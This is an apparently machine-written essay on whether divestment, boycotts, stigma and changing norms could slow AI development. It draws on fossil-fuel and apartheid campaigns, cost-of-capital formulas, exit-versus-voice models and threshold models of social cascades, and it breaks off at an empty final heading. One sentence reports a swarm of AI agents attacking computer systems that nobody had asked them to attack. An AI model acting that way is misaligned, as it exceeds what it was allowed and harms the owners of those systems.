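# Whether social pressure and changing norms can slow AI development

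## How social pressure could slow a technology

People outside government put social pressure on a technology when they try to restrain it by refusing to fund it, buy it, work on it or approve of it. Campaigners have used such pressure against slavery, apartheid, tobacco and fossil fuels, and by 2026 they were using it against companies that develop artificial intelligence. It may lead to new laws, but it does not depend on a national ban. Researchers disagree about whether it delays a technology or mainly lets opponents express disapproval.

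The best-known financial tool of social pressure is divestment, which means selling, or promising not to hold, the shares or bonds of a company or industry for moral or political reasons. A boycott is a refusal to buy or use a product. Either can add to stigma, which is moral disapproval of an industry or the people who work in it. A norm is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct that people uphold by approving and disapproving of one another, whether or not a law backs it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of Victorian dress, which hardly anyone wears in the street, even among people who find it handsome, because it is not socially accepted.

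AI's critics now imitate divestment campaigns that go back to the movement against apartheid, the system of racial rule in South Africa. From the 1960s to the 1990s, an international movement pressed investors and companies to withdraw from the country. *Fossil fuel divestment and climate change* (Braungardt, van den Bergh and Dunlop, 2019) found mixed evidence that this hurt companies financially, but a consensus that it influenced policy. Students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania began using the method against fossil fuels around 2010, and the writer Bill McKibben popularised it nationally in 2012. The number of institutions taking part rose from 181 in 2014 to 1,591 in 2023, according to *Voice Through Divestment*, and Stand.earth's *Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Commitments Database* now lists 1,731, with assets of about 40 trillion dollars. In November 2026, a coalition of unions,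 student groups and community organisations called Stop Funding Billionaires protested outside the offices of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and demanded that it cancel its first public sale of shares (Infobae, *Activistas protestan contra la salida a bolsa de Anthropic por el riesgo*, 2026). The coalition argued mainly about the retirement savings that would end up in the shares, though one protester whom police arrested on the day trading began also wanted a freeze on "reckless AI development", according to Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’*.

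Those 40 trillion dollars are the total assets of every institution with some kind of fossil-fuel pledge, not the amount withdrawn from oil companies. Lindsay Meiman of Stand.earth, the advocacy group that keeps the database, explained the method in CleanTechnica's *Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2025). A pension fund with 100 billion dollars, of which 2 billion is in coal, adds 100 billion to the total when it promises to sell the coal. Campaigners have been open about this. When they announced a total of 3.4 trillion dollars in a release carried by Common Dreams (2015), they added that uneven disclosure made the amount sold hard to track. The total also omits the assets of some institutions, and Braungardt and colleagues note that a fifth of those in a 2016 count had declined to report theirs. Oddly, the total is the same 40.76 trillion dollars as in November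 2025, although the database held 1,667 institutions then and holds 64 more now. The number of institutions is a fair guide to the movement's reach, but neither it nor the dollar total measures how much funding fossil-fuel companies have lost.

### What counts as a slowdown

Social pressure slows AI development if AI reaches a given level of capability, such as being able to do a certain job, later than it would have without the pressure. The slowdown is the time between those two dates. Only the actual date can be observed, so every claim about a slowdown rests on an estimate of when AI would otherwise have reached that level.

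On this definition, a technology can slow down and still advance quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly without halting training, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that progress would "still seem fast", but that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

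Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, show how one might put a number on such a delay. They measure capability by "time horizon": the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute, the computing power that developers used for research and training, also grew at a steady rate. In their model a system's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The algorithms improve as developers run experiments, which take compute as well. Given two steady trends, it follows that the horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of compute:

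future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

In a model by three researchers, if the growth rate of compute halves, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every fourteen months instead of every seven. The researchers also used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, AI could complete month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At a stricter standard of 80 per cent reliability, the delay was seven years.

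The cause in that exercise is a change in spending plans, but the same subtraction would apply if a campaign had cut the spending. The baseline also depends on the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits the improvement of algorithms, which rules out a burst of progress from AI systems doing the research themselves. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that something like this had begun, and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. With the baseline shifting like that, a campaign could delay developers by six months and the technology would still arrive sooner than forecasters had expected a year earlier.

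Changing how people use a technology is different from slowing its development. In his response to Amodei, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A boycott that makes a company withdraw a product or drop a customer may matter a great deal to the people affected without delaying the next model. Grace uses "slowing" more broadly, to include moving researchers and money from risky projects to safer ones. Restricting use can also slow development, since a product kept off the market earns nothing, and lost revenue may mean fewer computers later.

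### From a campaign to a later date

A campaign can slow a technology only through people who supply something its developers need. Investors supply money, customers supply revenue and employees supply skill. Neighbours can hold up a building site, and politicians can refuse legal permission. If enough of them hold back and the developer cannot find a substitute, the next advance is delayed. For AI, the main inputs are fairly well known. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the study behind the time-horizon measure, names compute and researcher time as the main inputs to AI research and development. A protest, whatever its size, does not delay AI development unless it reduces one of these inputs or leads to a law against using them.

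Social pressure could slow a technology through a financial channel, by making its funding scarcer or more expensive. It can also work through a discourse channel, by changing public debate, reputations and norms, which then change conduct or law. One act may do both. When a university sells its oil shares, the company loses a shareholder, and the university also tells its students and newspaper readers that it finds the business shameful.

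AI companies list many of these links in the documents they write for investors. Raimonde, in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, reported that Anthropic warned of regulatory hurdles to securing electricity if people came to believe it was raising their bills, and of damage to its reputation from the quarrel over data centres. The company also said that some investors might choose not to invest. In May 2026, Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* quoted a warning in SpaceX's prospectus that social unrest or government restrictions could impair its ability to develop AI. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the documents are evidence of which links lawyers think could break but don't establish that any has.

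A campaign can succeed at an early stage and fail at a later one, and fossil fuel divestment is the clearest example. *Market reaction to fossil fuel divestment announcements* examined 116 divestments from American companies and found that share prices fell but the companies barely changed how they did business. Pereira, Pauw and Höffken note in *How Effective Is the Fossil‐Fuel Divestment Movement?* that, despite the movement's 1,731 pledges, global emissions continue to rise and banks and investors continue to finance the industry. The industry's reputation, which the campaign had set out to damage, has since recovered. Something similar happened with AI in the spring of 2026, when Axios described audiences booing executives and protests frustrating data-centre projects while investors continued to invest heavily.

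The effect of social pressure on AI development can shrink at several steps, and these reductions multiply. For example, a campaign might persuade investors who would have supplied a tenth of an AI company's new funding to refuse. If other investors replace four-fifths of that money, funding falls by 2 per cent. If the company then covers half of the shortfall by cutting its marketing budget, its spending on computers and researchers falls by 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but in general a large effect on the first group of people can shrink to almost nothing by the time it reaches a laboratory. However, if opponents block something that nobody else can supply, such as a permit or a connection to the electricity grid, even a small group may cause a long delay.

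### Old shares and new money

Most share trading takes place between investors. When a pension fund sells its stake in an oil company, another investor pays the fund for it. The company is not a party to the sale, so the amount of money it has doesn't change. Braungardt and colleagues conclude that as long as others are willing to buy, the share price hardly moves and the sale has no economic effect on the company.

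When a company issues new shares or bonds, however, as Anthropic did in November 2026, the buyer's money goes to the company, so an investor who refuses to buy withholds funds it could have spent. A company with plenty of cash may still not be affected for some time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's October filing, thezvi calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. But it also had about $800 billion in commitments to buy compute, so even this large reserve could run out.

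Selling existing shares can still affect a company indirectly, by lowering its share price. A company that wants to raise a billion dollars must issue 10 million new shares at 100 dollars each, but 12.5 million if divestment has pushed the price down to 80, so its existing owners give up more of the business for the same money. Economists call this a rise in the cost of capital, the return that investors require before they will fund a company. A data centre that the company expects to earn 9 per cent is worth building if investors require 8 per cent, but not if they require 10. Analysts measure these changes, which are often tiny, in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Divestment's supporters and critics in finance disagree mainly about how many basis points a given amount of selling can add.

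### Why the cause is hard to establish

A company that slows down after a campaign may have done so for unrelated reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI had recently paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little more than two weeks, and its largest planned training run was on hold while it put new guardrails in place, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Public hostility to AI had been growing for months, but a swarm of AI agents had also just attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack, and companies were seeing AI speed up its own development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited those last two developments as his reasons for wanting a slower pace. Perhaps an angrier public made it easier for him and his rivals to call for one. That would be difficult to prove, and it would be even harder to estimate how many weeks of delay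 resulted.

The record of fossil-fuel divestment is similarly hard to interpret. Once governments promise to cut emissions, high-carbon companies become riskier to own, so even investors with no moral objection to oil have reason to sell. A count of sales doesn't separate these investors from those the campaign persuaded. *Voice Through Divestment* points out that many pledges came before the government promises, and argues that the movement also prompted the sales made to reduce risk. That is plausible, but the timing is only weak evidence for it. Some pledges also changed little or nothing. In a study cited by Braungardt and colleagues, one college president said that the college was "already virtually out" of fossil fuels by the time the campaign reached it.

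Researchers would ideally compare a company or county under pressure with a similar one that campaigners had left alone. This comparison can be distorted by leakage, the share of blocked activity that reappears at another company, place or time. If protesters stop a data centre in one county and the developer builds it in the next, comparing the two counties would show a large effect even though the total number of data centres hasn't changed. Researchers also don't agree on what the comparison should measure. Pereira and colleagues reviewed 69 articles on the fossil-fuel movement and found serious gaps in how scholars define and evaluate its effectiveness, partly because its aims keep shifting and are often outside its direct influence.

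The evidence is hard to interpret, and people have drawn very different conclusions from it. Sceptics hold that selling shares barely affects a company because somebody else buys them. Plantinga (2024), reviewing the research on fossil fuels, judged the financial and environmental impact to be very limited. Supporters reply that divestment works through stigma and changed norms. A University of Cambridge report sets out their reasoning that a disgraced industry loses political power and public debate shifts until new policies become possible. Grace likewise expects broad condemnation of AI progress to influence job choices, laboratory policies and national laws. Others think that pressure mostly moves AI development elsewhere or backfires. They can cite Anthropic's statement, reported in TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*, that it was expanding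 its data centres abroad to depend less on the United States.

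## The view that selling shares barely affects a company

Economists who doubt that divestment works accept that a company suffers when its share price falls, but they argue that selling by a minority of investors hardly lowers the price, because other investors will readily swap one large group of shares for another.

Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, produced the first formal model of how refusing to own a company's shares affects its behaviour. In the model, some investors refuse to own polluting companies, so the others have to own more of them than they otherwise would. This concentrates the other investors' risk, which they accept only if the shares are cheap enough to promise a higher return, and that raises the polluters' cost of capital. A polluter cleans up once this penalty costs more than the clean-up. Using what they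 considered realistic figures, they calculated that green investors would need to control more than 20 per cent of funds before any polluter reformed. Evidence at the time put green investors' share at 10 per cent at most.

A polluter in this model can install cleaner equipment and keep selling the same product. An AI company that agreed to develop its models more slowly would give up part of what its investors are paying for, so the penalty would probably have to be much larger to persuade it.

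### How much a sale adds to the cost of capital

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, first argue that a company's new owners won't improve it. People who sell shares for moral reasons probably care more about the company's conduct than the buyers do, so the sale leaves managers with less demanding shareholders. Any useful effect has to come through the cost of capital, and they derive a short formula for that effect.

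Suppose campaigners target companies that make up 27 per cent of the stock market, and investors with 2 per cent of all wealth sell their shares in them. The other investors must then hold all of the targeted shares, which rise from $27 to about $27.55 of every $100 they have invested. In general, their holding grows by a fraction g/(1 − g), where g is the fraction of wealth held by investors who divest. If investors with half of all wealth divested, the others would have to double their holding.

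How reluctant the remaining investors are to hold more of the targeted shares depends on how different those shares are from the rest. The remaining investors buy targeted shares from the divestors and sell them other shares. If the two groups of shares rise and fall together, this exchange leaves the remaining investors' portfolios about as risky as before. The correlation between the groups, r, is 1 if they move in perfect step and 0 if their movements are unrelated. The other shares can account for a proportion r² of the targeted shares' ups and downs, and investors need extra compensation only for the remainder, 1 − r². When r is 0.93, the remainder is about 14 per cent.

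The last ingredient is the market risk premium, the extra annual return that investors require for holding shares instead of safe assets. Multiplying everything together gives the rise in the targeted companies' cost of capital compared with everyone else's:

change in cost of capital = market risk premium × targeted share of the market × g/(1 − g) × (1 − r²)

Berk and van Binsbergen set the premium at 6 per cent, its historical level. They counted a company as targeted if it was in a broad American share index but the index provider, FTSE, had left it out of FTSE4Good, its index of responsible companies. Such companies made up 27 per cent of the market, and their correlation with the rest was 0.93. For g they used 2 per cent, the fraction of mutual-fund money in funds that choose companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds:

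6% × 0.27 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.44 basis points

A project that had to earn 8 per cent before the sale would now have to earn 8.0044 per cent. A board is very unlikely to cancel a project over such a small difference.

The input g is the easiest to dispute. Industry groups that promote ethical investing have put it as high as 33 per cent, which raises the result to 10.6 basis points, or about a tenth of a percentage point. Berk and van Binsbergen also tried a narrower set of targets, the shares that no socially conscious fund held. These made up 18 per cent of the market but were harder to replace, with a correlation of 0.8. With g back at 2 per cent, the result was 0.79 basis points.

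The effect grows slowly at first and then very fast, since g/(1 − g) is about 0.5 when a third of wealth divests but 4 when four-fifths does. In the 27 per cent case, g has to be about 82 per cent for the cost of capital to rise by a full percentage point. The targeted companies would then be worth one and a half times the remaining investors' total wealth, so those investors would have to borrow to hold them. Berk and van Binsbergen likewise conclude that divestors would need over 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk gave a figure of 86 per cent from an earlier version of the work. These figures are far above the 20 per cent in the 2001 model, at least partly because that model estimates how much divestment would make companies reform, and a small penalty may be enough if a company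 can reform cheaply.

Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in actual share prices. If ethical investors' money matters, a company's share price should rise when the FTSE4Good index adds it and fall when the index drops it. Using quarterly returns and index membership from 2002 to 2021, they found that joining raised the share price by 0.24 per cent, too little to distinguish from zero. Dividing a price change by the share's duration, roughly the average wait for its payouts, gives the change in the cost of capital. If that wait is 25 years, the change is about one basis point.

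This test is less decisive than it sounds. The largest social index fund, run by Vanguard, held about $12 billion in 2021, in a stock market worth about $50 trillion, so it can't have bought or sold much of any one company. The result fits the formula's prediction that a little divestment does very little, but it doesn't show what a much larger campaign would do. The test may also cover the wrong period. *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2024) found that the effects came mainly when investors learned that a green index was being set up. A study of companies joining and leaving an established index would miss those effects.

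### The same calculation for AI

AI companies make up a much larger share of the market than the companies in the original calculation. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counted 41 AI-related companies that together made up 48.68 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Goldman Sachs had put the share close to 45 per cent in April, up from about 25 per cent in late 2022, according to investingLive's *AI stocks near 45% of S&P 500 weight* (2026). Bianco's figure is on the high side for use in the formula, because the list includes eight utilities, and somebody who objected to AI laboratories might well keep their shares in a power company.

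AI shares may also be harder to replace. An investor who wants to profit from AI can't do so by buying shares in a supermarket chain, whereas ordinary industrial companies are often similar to one another. The table keeps the 6 per cent risk premium and the 49 per cent market share, and uses three correlations, the first two from Berk and van Binsbergen. The third, 0.5, is hypothetical and represents a market in which AI shares move largely independently of the rest of the market.

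| Share of wealth that divests | Correlation 0.93 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 basis points | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 11.8 | 24.5 |
| 33% | 19.6 | 52.1 | 108.6 |

With 2 per cent of wealth divesting and a correlation of 0.8, the effect is about five times as large as in the original case, but still only 2.2 basis points. Even if AI shares had no correlation with the rest of the market, 2 per cent of wealth could add no more than 6 basis points. For the effect to reach a full percentage point, a third of all wealth would have to divest and AI shares would have to be very unlike other shares. The 2 per cent figure is a high estimate for AI, since it covers every kind of ESG fund, and many people who avoid coal or tobacco don't object to owning shares in a software company.

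Two features of the market would make the effect larger. The short formula leaves out a term for volatility, because the targeted shares in the original data were about as volatile as the market. If AI shares are one and a half times as volatile, the effect is multiplied by 1.5 squared, rising from 2.2 basis points to nearly 5. The formula also assumes that every remaining investor will buy more of a share when it gets cheaper. Index funds don't, since they hold each company in proportion to its size. Berk and van Binsbergen put index and exchange-traded funds at $12 trillion in 2021. If all of that was in American shares, investors holding about a quarter of the market would not buy the shares being sold, and the effect would grow by another third. Even with both corrections, the effect is between 6 and 7 basis points.

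Ordinary changes in investors' opinions have far larger effects. In early November 2026, American technology shares cost 17.1 times the profits that analysts expected over the next year, down from more than 32 times in October 2025, according to CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026). Expected annual profit per $100 of shares therefore rose from $3.10 to about $5.85, or by about 270 basis points. This is only a rough guide to the cost of capital, and higher profit forecasts must explain part of the change, since the sector's shares were still up for the year. But the shares had also fallen for a month, and CNA reported that investors feared Democratic victories in the midterm elections would slow spending on data centres. If campaigners can influence elections, they may affect AI companies' share prices more that way than by selling shares.

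### Where the formula does not apply

The formula describes a market in which anyone can buy any company's shares at any time, but private companies' shares aren't sold that way. These companies raise money in occasional rounds from a limited group of investors. If one of the larger investors refuses, the company could be left well short of money, unless others are waiting to invest. OpenAI was still in this position at the end of 2026, when its public share sale was only planned.

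It also doesn't cover newly issued shares. Berk and van Binsbergen expect that refusing to buy these would achieve little too. They argue that plenty of other investors will fund a project if it is expected to earn more than it costs. They think an ethical investor has more effect by paying for worthwhile projects that would lose money, because nobody else will fund them.

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 was a small test of this view. In October, SOC Investment Group, a shareholder advocacy organisation in Washington, wrote to Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, which were underwriting the sale, and urged them to postpone it. In November it urged prospective investors to be cautious. The group's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the letters, which belonged to a campaign about investment risk and corporate governance more than to a moral boycott. The sale went ahead within weeks.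 Shortly beforehand, potential investors had doubted that the company could list in November, but CNA linked those doubts partly to the fall in technology shares.

Unlike an investor who sells shares, a bank that refuses to lend withholds money directly from the company, which then has to find another lender, who may charge more. *Exit versus Voice*, a paper on the choice between selling and voting, cites a review by Quigley, Bugden and Odgers (2020), which found that shunning publicly traded shares had little or no lasting effect but that avoiding other kinds of asset could change valuations and the cost of capital. Evidence about shares therefore isn't enough to predict what would happen if banks stopped lending to data-centre developers.

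### Selling or voting

If selling does so little, concerned investors might do better to keep their shares and vote, as Berk recommends in the Stanford Graduate School of Business interview. He estimates that about 18 per cent of stocks had never been bought by ESG funds. He argues that investors with much less than 18 per cent of the market's wealth could change how those companies behave, since replacing the management often doesn't take a majority stake.

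Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, work out when it is better to sell shares or boycott products ("exit") and when it is better to vote or negotiate with management ("voice"). In their model, a company does a certain amount of harm, which it can prevent at a certain cost. Some investors care only about their own money, while others give at least a little weight to everyone else's welfare.

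When a majority of investors care even slightly about others, voting produces the best result for society. A shareholder with small stakes in many companies loses almost nothing if one of them spends money to avoid harming others. The paper illustrates this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million on incinerating a toxic chemical instead of releasing it into the Ohio River, where it did an estimated $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family, which owned about a fifth of DuPont, would have borne $3.8 million of the cost, while someone with $500,000 spread across the American stock market would have borne 19 cents. The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the Bronfmans had any part in the decision. But it shows why large shareholders, whom economists usually value for keeping managers in line, may be the wrong people to decide how much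 a company should spend to prevent harm to outsiders.

Selling works less well because when responsible investors sell, the share price falls and selfish investors buy more. If 10 per cent of investors divest, fewer than 10 per cent of companies reform. Divestors also accept lower returns, so only people who care a great deal will take part. In a market where every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody would divest unless some investors valued a stranger's dollar at 4 cents or more. A diversified investor would vote for the incinerator even if they valued a stranger's dollar at less than a hundred-thousandth of a cent.

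Selling is the better strategy when most investors are purely selfish, because a vote would always fail, while a committed minority can at least push prices down a little by selling. Broccardo and colleagues find that even then, selling never achieves all the worthwhile reform. It can also do harm if the most committed investors push companies into changes that cost society more than the damage they prevent. Divestment is more likely to succeed if each investor who sells makes selling more attractive to others. A large fund's decision can then bring in many investors who were already nearly willing. The same reasoning applies to workers who refuse to join a company. Broccardo and colleagues expect them to be more effective than customers if they are highly qualified and hard to replace, as AI researchers are.

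Voting is harder at AI companies than in the model. Broccardo and colleagues say it is infeasible where one person controls most of the votes, and give Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook, now Meta, as their example. Outsiders also can't vote when a company is private. Founders who expect trouble can protect themselves before going public by keeping a class of shares with extra votes. SOC Investment Group complains that technology executives do this. At the end of November 2026 it announced shareholder proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, asking each to report the financial return on its AI investments. The proposals don't ask anyone to develop AI more slowly, but shareholders might press for less spending if the returns turned out to be poor.

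Diversified investors also have much more at stake in AI than they had in DuPont's incinerator. By Bianco's figures, an investor with $500,000 in an S&P 500 index fund has about $243,000 of it in AI-related companies. If a general slowdown in AI development cut the value of those shares by a tenth, the investor would lose about $24,300. In the basic model the larger stake makes no difference, because the benefit to society grows in proportion to the loss. But people who would give up 19 cents for the public good may not give up $24,300. Broccardo and colleagues accept that if each additional dollar of loss hurts more than the last, investors may vote against reforming all their companies at once, even when society would gain from it.

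There is little evidence that shareholders can persuade companies to make sacrifices on that scale. Border to Coast's *Divestment and Engagement in the Context of Climate Change*, a review that Tom Gosling of London Business School wrote for the British pension manager, concludes that most academic opinion favours engaging with companies over selling their shares. It also finds no systematic evidence that investors have got companies to take strong climate action against their own long-term financial interests. The successes researchers count are often very modest, such as a promise to disclose more. By analogy, shareholders might persuade an AI company to publish more about its safety testing, but would find it much harder to persuade it to train fewer models.

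Selling shares can, however, change what people care about. Broccardo and colleagues leave this advantage out of their model and call the omission its biggest limitation. Newspapers cover a shareholder vote at most twice, when the company announces it and when it counts the votes. A divestment campaign can make news every time a famous person or institution joins, and it puts pressure even on people who are indifferent to the cause. A determined minority that would lose every shareholder vote may succeed this way, whether or not its aim is good for society.

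## The view that stigma and changed norms do the work

Bill McKibben, who turned fossil-fuel divestment into a national campaign in the United States, agrees with the economists that selling shares does an oil company no direct harm, because "someone else will simply buy the stock when it's sold" (Nonprofit Quarterly, *McKibben on Why Fossil Fuel Divestment Makes Pragmatic Sense*). His target was the industry's political influence. When Dumaine (2013), in *One man's quest to loosen fossil fuel's grip*, remarked that campaigners couldn't put Exxon out of business, McKibben answered that they meant to "politically bankrupt" it.

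McKibben (2012) wrote in *Global Warming's Terrifying New Math* that people could emit another 565 gigatons of carbon dioxide by 2050 and still have a reasonable hope of keeping warming below two degrees. Burning the reserves of fossil-fuel companies and oil-producing states would release 2,795 gigatons. He reasoned that an effective climate law would leave four-fifths of those reserves in the ground, so the industry had an enormous incentive to prevent one. McKibben (2013) proposed in *The Case for Fossil-Fuel Divestment* that colleges and churches turn the companies into "pariahs" to weaken the companies' influence over politicians. He took tobacco as the model, telling readers of a Christian magazine that the first task was to make people see oil companies as they saw cigarette makers.

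This aim also explains why he preferred selling shares to voting them. He told Dumaine that shareholder votes suit a company with a fault it can correct, such as low wages at Apple's suppliers, but that with fossil fuels "the flaw is the business plan". People who want AI development to slow down have a similar complaint about AI companies, whose business is selling more capable models. An AI company could publish more safety tests without changing that business.

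### How disapproval reaches a company

*Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) gave the fullest early account of how stigma could hurt a company even when shareholders selling their stock had barely affected it. The paper draws on management research to divide the process into six steps. People notice that a company has violated their expectations and hold it responsible. The company explains itself, and they reject the explanation. They then work out among themselves what the episode means, and some begin to punish the company socially. If the stigma sticks, even people who were neutral or friendly come to see the company as fundamentally flawed. Finally, the people who deal with the company start to treat it differently. The process can stop early, for example if the public accepts the company's explanation.

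Customers and business partners may leave because they fear being tainted. Revlon, the cosmetics company, sold its South African operation after customer groups threatened a boycott, and bad press led Motorola to give up its defence business. Ansar and colleagues expect a despised company to have more trouble hiring, and politicians to avoid it for fear of losing votes. Officials may also deny it licences or public contracts. Lenders are a promising target because companies get loans from a fairly small number of banks, whereas almost anyone can buy shares. Insurers may matter as well, because a mine that can't get insurance is in trouble no matter who owns its shares. *Impacts of the Fossil Fuel Divestment Movement* (2018) reports that insurance companies had withdrawn $20 billion from coal investments and that a growing number refused to cover new coal projects.

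Stigma can influence investors who have no moral objection to a company. Suppose a coal company earns $100 million a year and investors see a 10 per cent chance of a carbon tax that would halve its profits. They expect $95 million on average. If a campaign convinces them that the chance is 40 per cent, they expect $80 million, and the company loses about 16 per cent of its value before any legislator has voted. These figures are invented, but they show how a campaign could do far more damage by changing political expectations than by getting investors to sell their shares. Berk and van Binsbergen found that such sales would add less than a basis point to the cost of capital. Something similar may have happened in AI in November 2026, when investors feared that Democratic election victories would slow spending on data centres.

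Ansar and colleagues compare ExxonMobil with Rosneft, the Russian oil company, to show how much a bad name can lower a company's value. In 2013, investors valued Exxon at $6 per barrel of reserves and Rosneft at $2.50. The researchers attribute the gap to the stigma of Rosneft's weak corporate governance. The comparison is not very convincing, because the Russian state controls Rosneft and investors had practical reasons to doubt that they would ever see the profits. They would have paid less for the shares even if nobody had disapproved of the company.

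The evidence that stigma leads to laws is stronger, but Ansar and colleagues overstate it. They write that almost every divestment campaign they reviewed, against targets from pornography to apartheid, succeeded in lobbying for restrictive legislation. But their table of nine past campaigns lists no indirect outcome for four: biotechnology, gambling, nuclear power and pornography. They may have lacked data on these. The dates for tobacco don't fit either, because the first restrictive law they mention is from 1969 and they date tobacco divestment from the 1980s. Stigma may well have helped bring about the later taxes and lawsuits, but investors seem to have joined a campaign that doctors had started.

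Companies can also shed stigma without giving up the business that caused it. Philip Morris attracted most of the public's anger at cigarette makers until it bought food companies. Disapproval then fell, even as the company strengthened its position as the world's leading cigarette producer. BP adopted a sunflower logo and the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", and in 2001 it had the most valuable brand of any fossil-fuel company. After its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP did not get permission for a new drilling operation there until October 2011. Ansar and colleagues concluded that stigma would slow fossil-fuel companies down but was unlikely to threaten their survival. Campaigners who only want to delay AI could be satisfied with a similar effect, provided the stigma affected what developers build and not just how they advertise.

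### What researchers count as success

In their 2026 review, Pereira and colleagues found that scholars discuss the fossil-fuel movement's effectiveness under six themes. Only one is financial. The others are the erosion of the industry's social licence (the public's willingness to let it operate), the framing of the debate, public awareness, the empowerment of participants, and legal mechanisms. The reviewers group the themes into three orders of impact: changing the public narrative, gaining the power to set the political agenda, and contesting institutional norms. For example, a university might stop assuming that it must invest purely for profit.

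They also argue for a fourth order of impact, restrictive legislation, because the movement's other gains have proved fragile. The industry's reputation has recovered, which they link to geopolitical instability and renewed climate denial. Unlike a law, which stays in force until somebody repeals it, public disapproval can fade as soon as people have something more urgent to worry about. That makes it harder to rely on stigma alone to restrain AI developers for many years.

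A movement can do well on several of these measures without delaying anything. *Impacts of the Fossil Fuel Divestment Movement* describes students who had found climate change too large and abstract to act on until divestment gave them a goal they could reach. Some of them went on to other campaigns. Nearly half of British universities had pledged to divest, usually after pressure from students. The author judged the movement's effect on public debate to be significant but found it hard to separate from the effects of other changes at the time. The evidence came partly from twelve interviews, several with current or former activists, who may have overrated what they achieved. Other researchers have looked for the effect in newspaper archives and survey experiments, with conflicting results.

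### How norms spread

In 1998, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described the life of an international norm in three stages. First, advocates they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that a familiar practice is wrong. They often have to act in ways their contemporaries find improper, as the suffragettes did when they broke windows and went on hunger strike. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and begins to cascade. Other governments then adopt it largely because they want to be respected, even if nobody at home is asking for it. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it, which is why few governments today would consider debating whether women should vote.

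Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that the tipping point usually comes when about a third of states have adopted a norm, although some states count for more than others. About 60 countries supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink also stressed that many norms never reach the tipping point.

According to Ansar and colleagues, divestment campaigns begin with religious groups and public-health bodies, spread to universities and cities, and finally reach the wider market. In the campaign against apartheid, American churches pledged in 1980 to withdraw $250 million from banks with ties to South Africa. Harvard and Columbia sold shares in 1986 and 1987, and their prestige made it easier for less famous institutions to follow. Companies and banks outside the United States were pulling out by the end of the decade.

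A model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 explains why some campaigns take off while others that look just as promising do not. He assumed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will join in. In his example, 100 people are in a square, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join in. Two rioters are enough for the next person, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold was 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act. Changing one person's threshold is therefore enough to reduce a riot of 100 people to one person breaking a window.

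The example doesn't depend on such a neat row of thresholds. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12, the process stops after about 4 people join, but if it is 13, nearly everyone joins. An opinion poll couldn't measure a difference this small.

Nobody can therefore reliably tell how close a norm is to tipping. Suppose some researchers at an AI company would resign if enough of their colleagues did. If one person resigns, the rest might be content, or one more resignation might lead many others to leave. Supporters of social pressure can fairly reply to sceptics that past campaigns often looked hopeless until shortly before they succeeded. But a campaign can also remain one person short of a cascade indefinitely, and the same uncertainty means that supporters have no good grounds for predicting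 success.

Granovetter's model treats everyone as equally visible, although he also considered what happens when people give more weight to friends than to strangers. This matters for AI because a researcher whose friends mostly work at AI companies may hardly notice that the rest of the country has turned against the industry. The model also leaves out that people judge how many others agree with them by what they hear, so when most people who share a view keep quiet, they can believe they are in the minority even if they are not. Publicity for a poll or a march might then start a cascade even if it changed nobody's opinion of AI.

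### The case that stigma could slow AI

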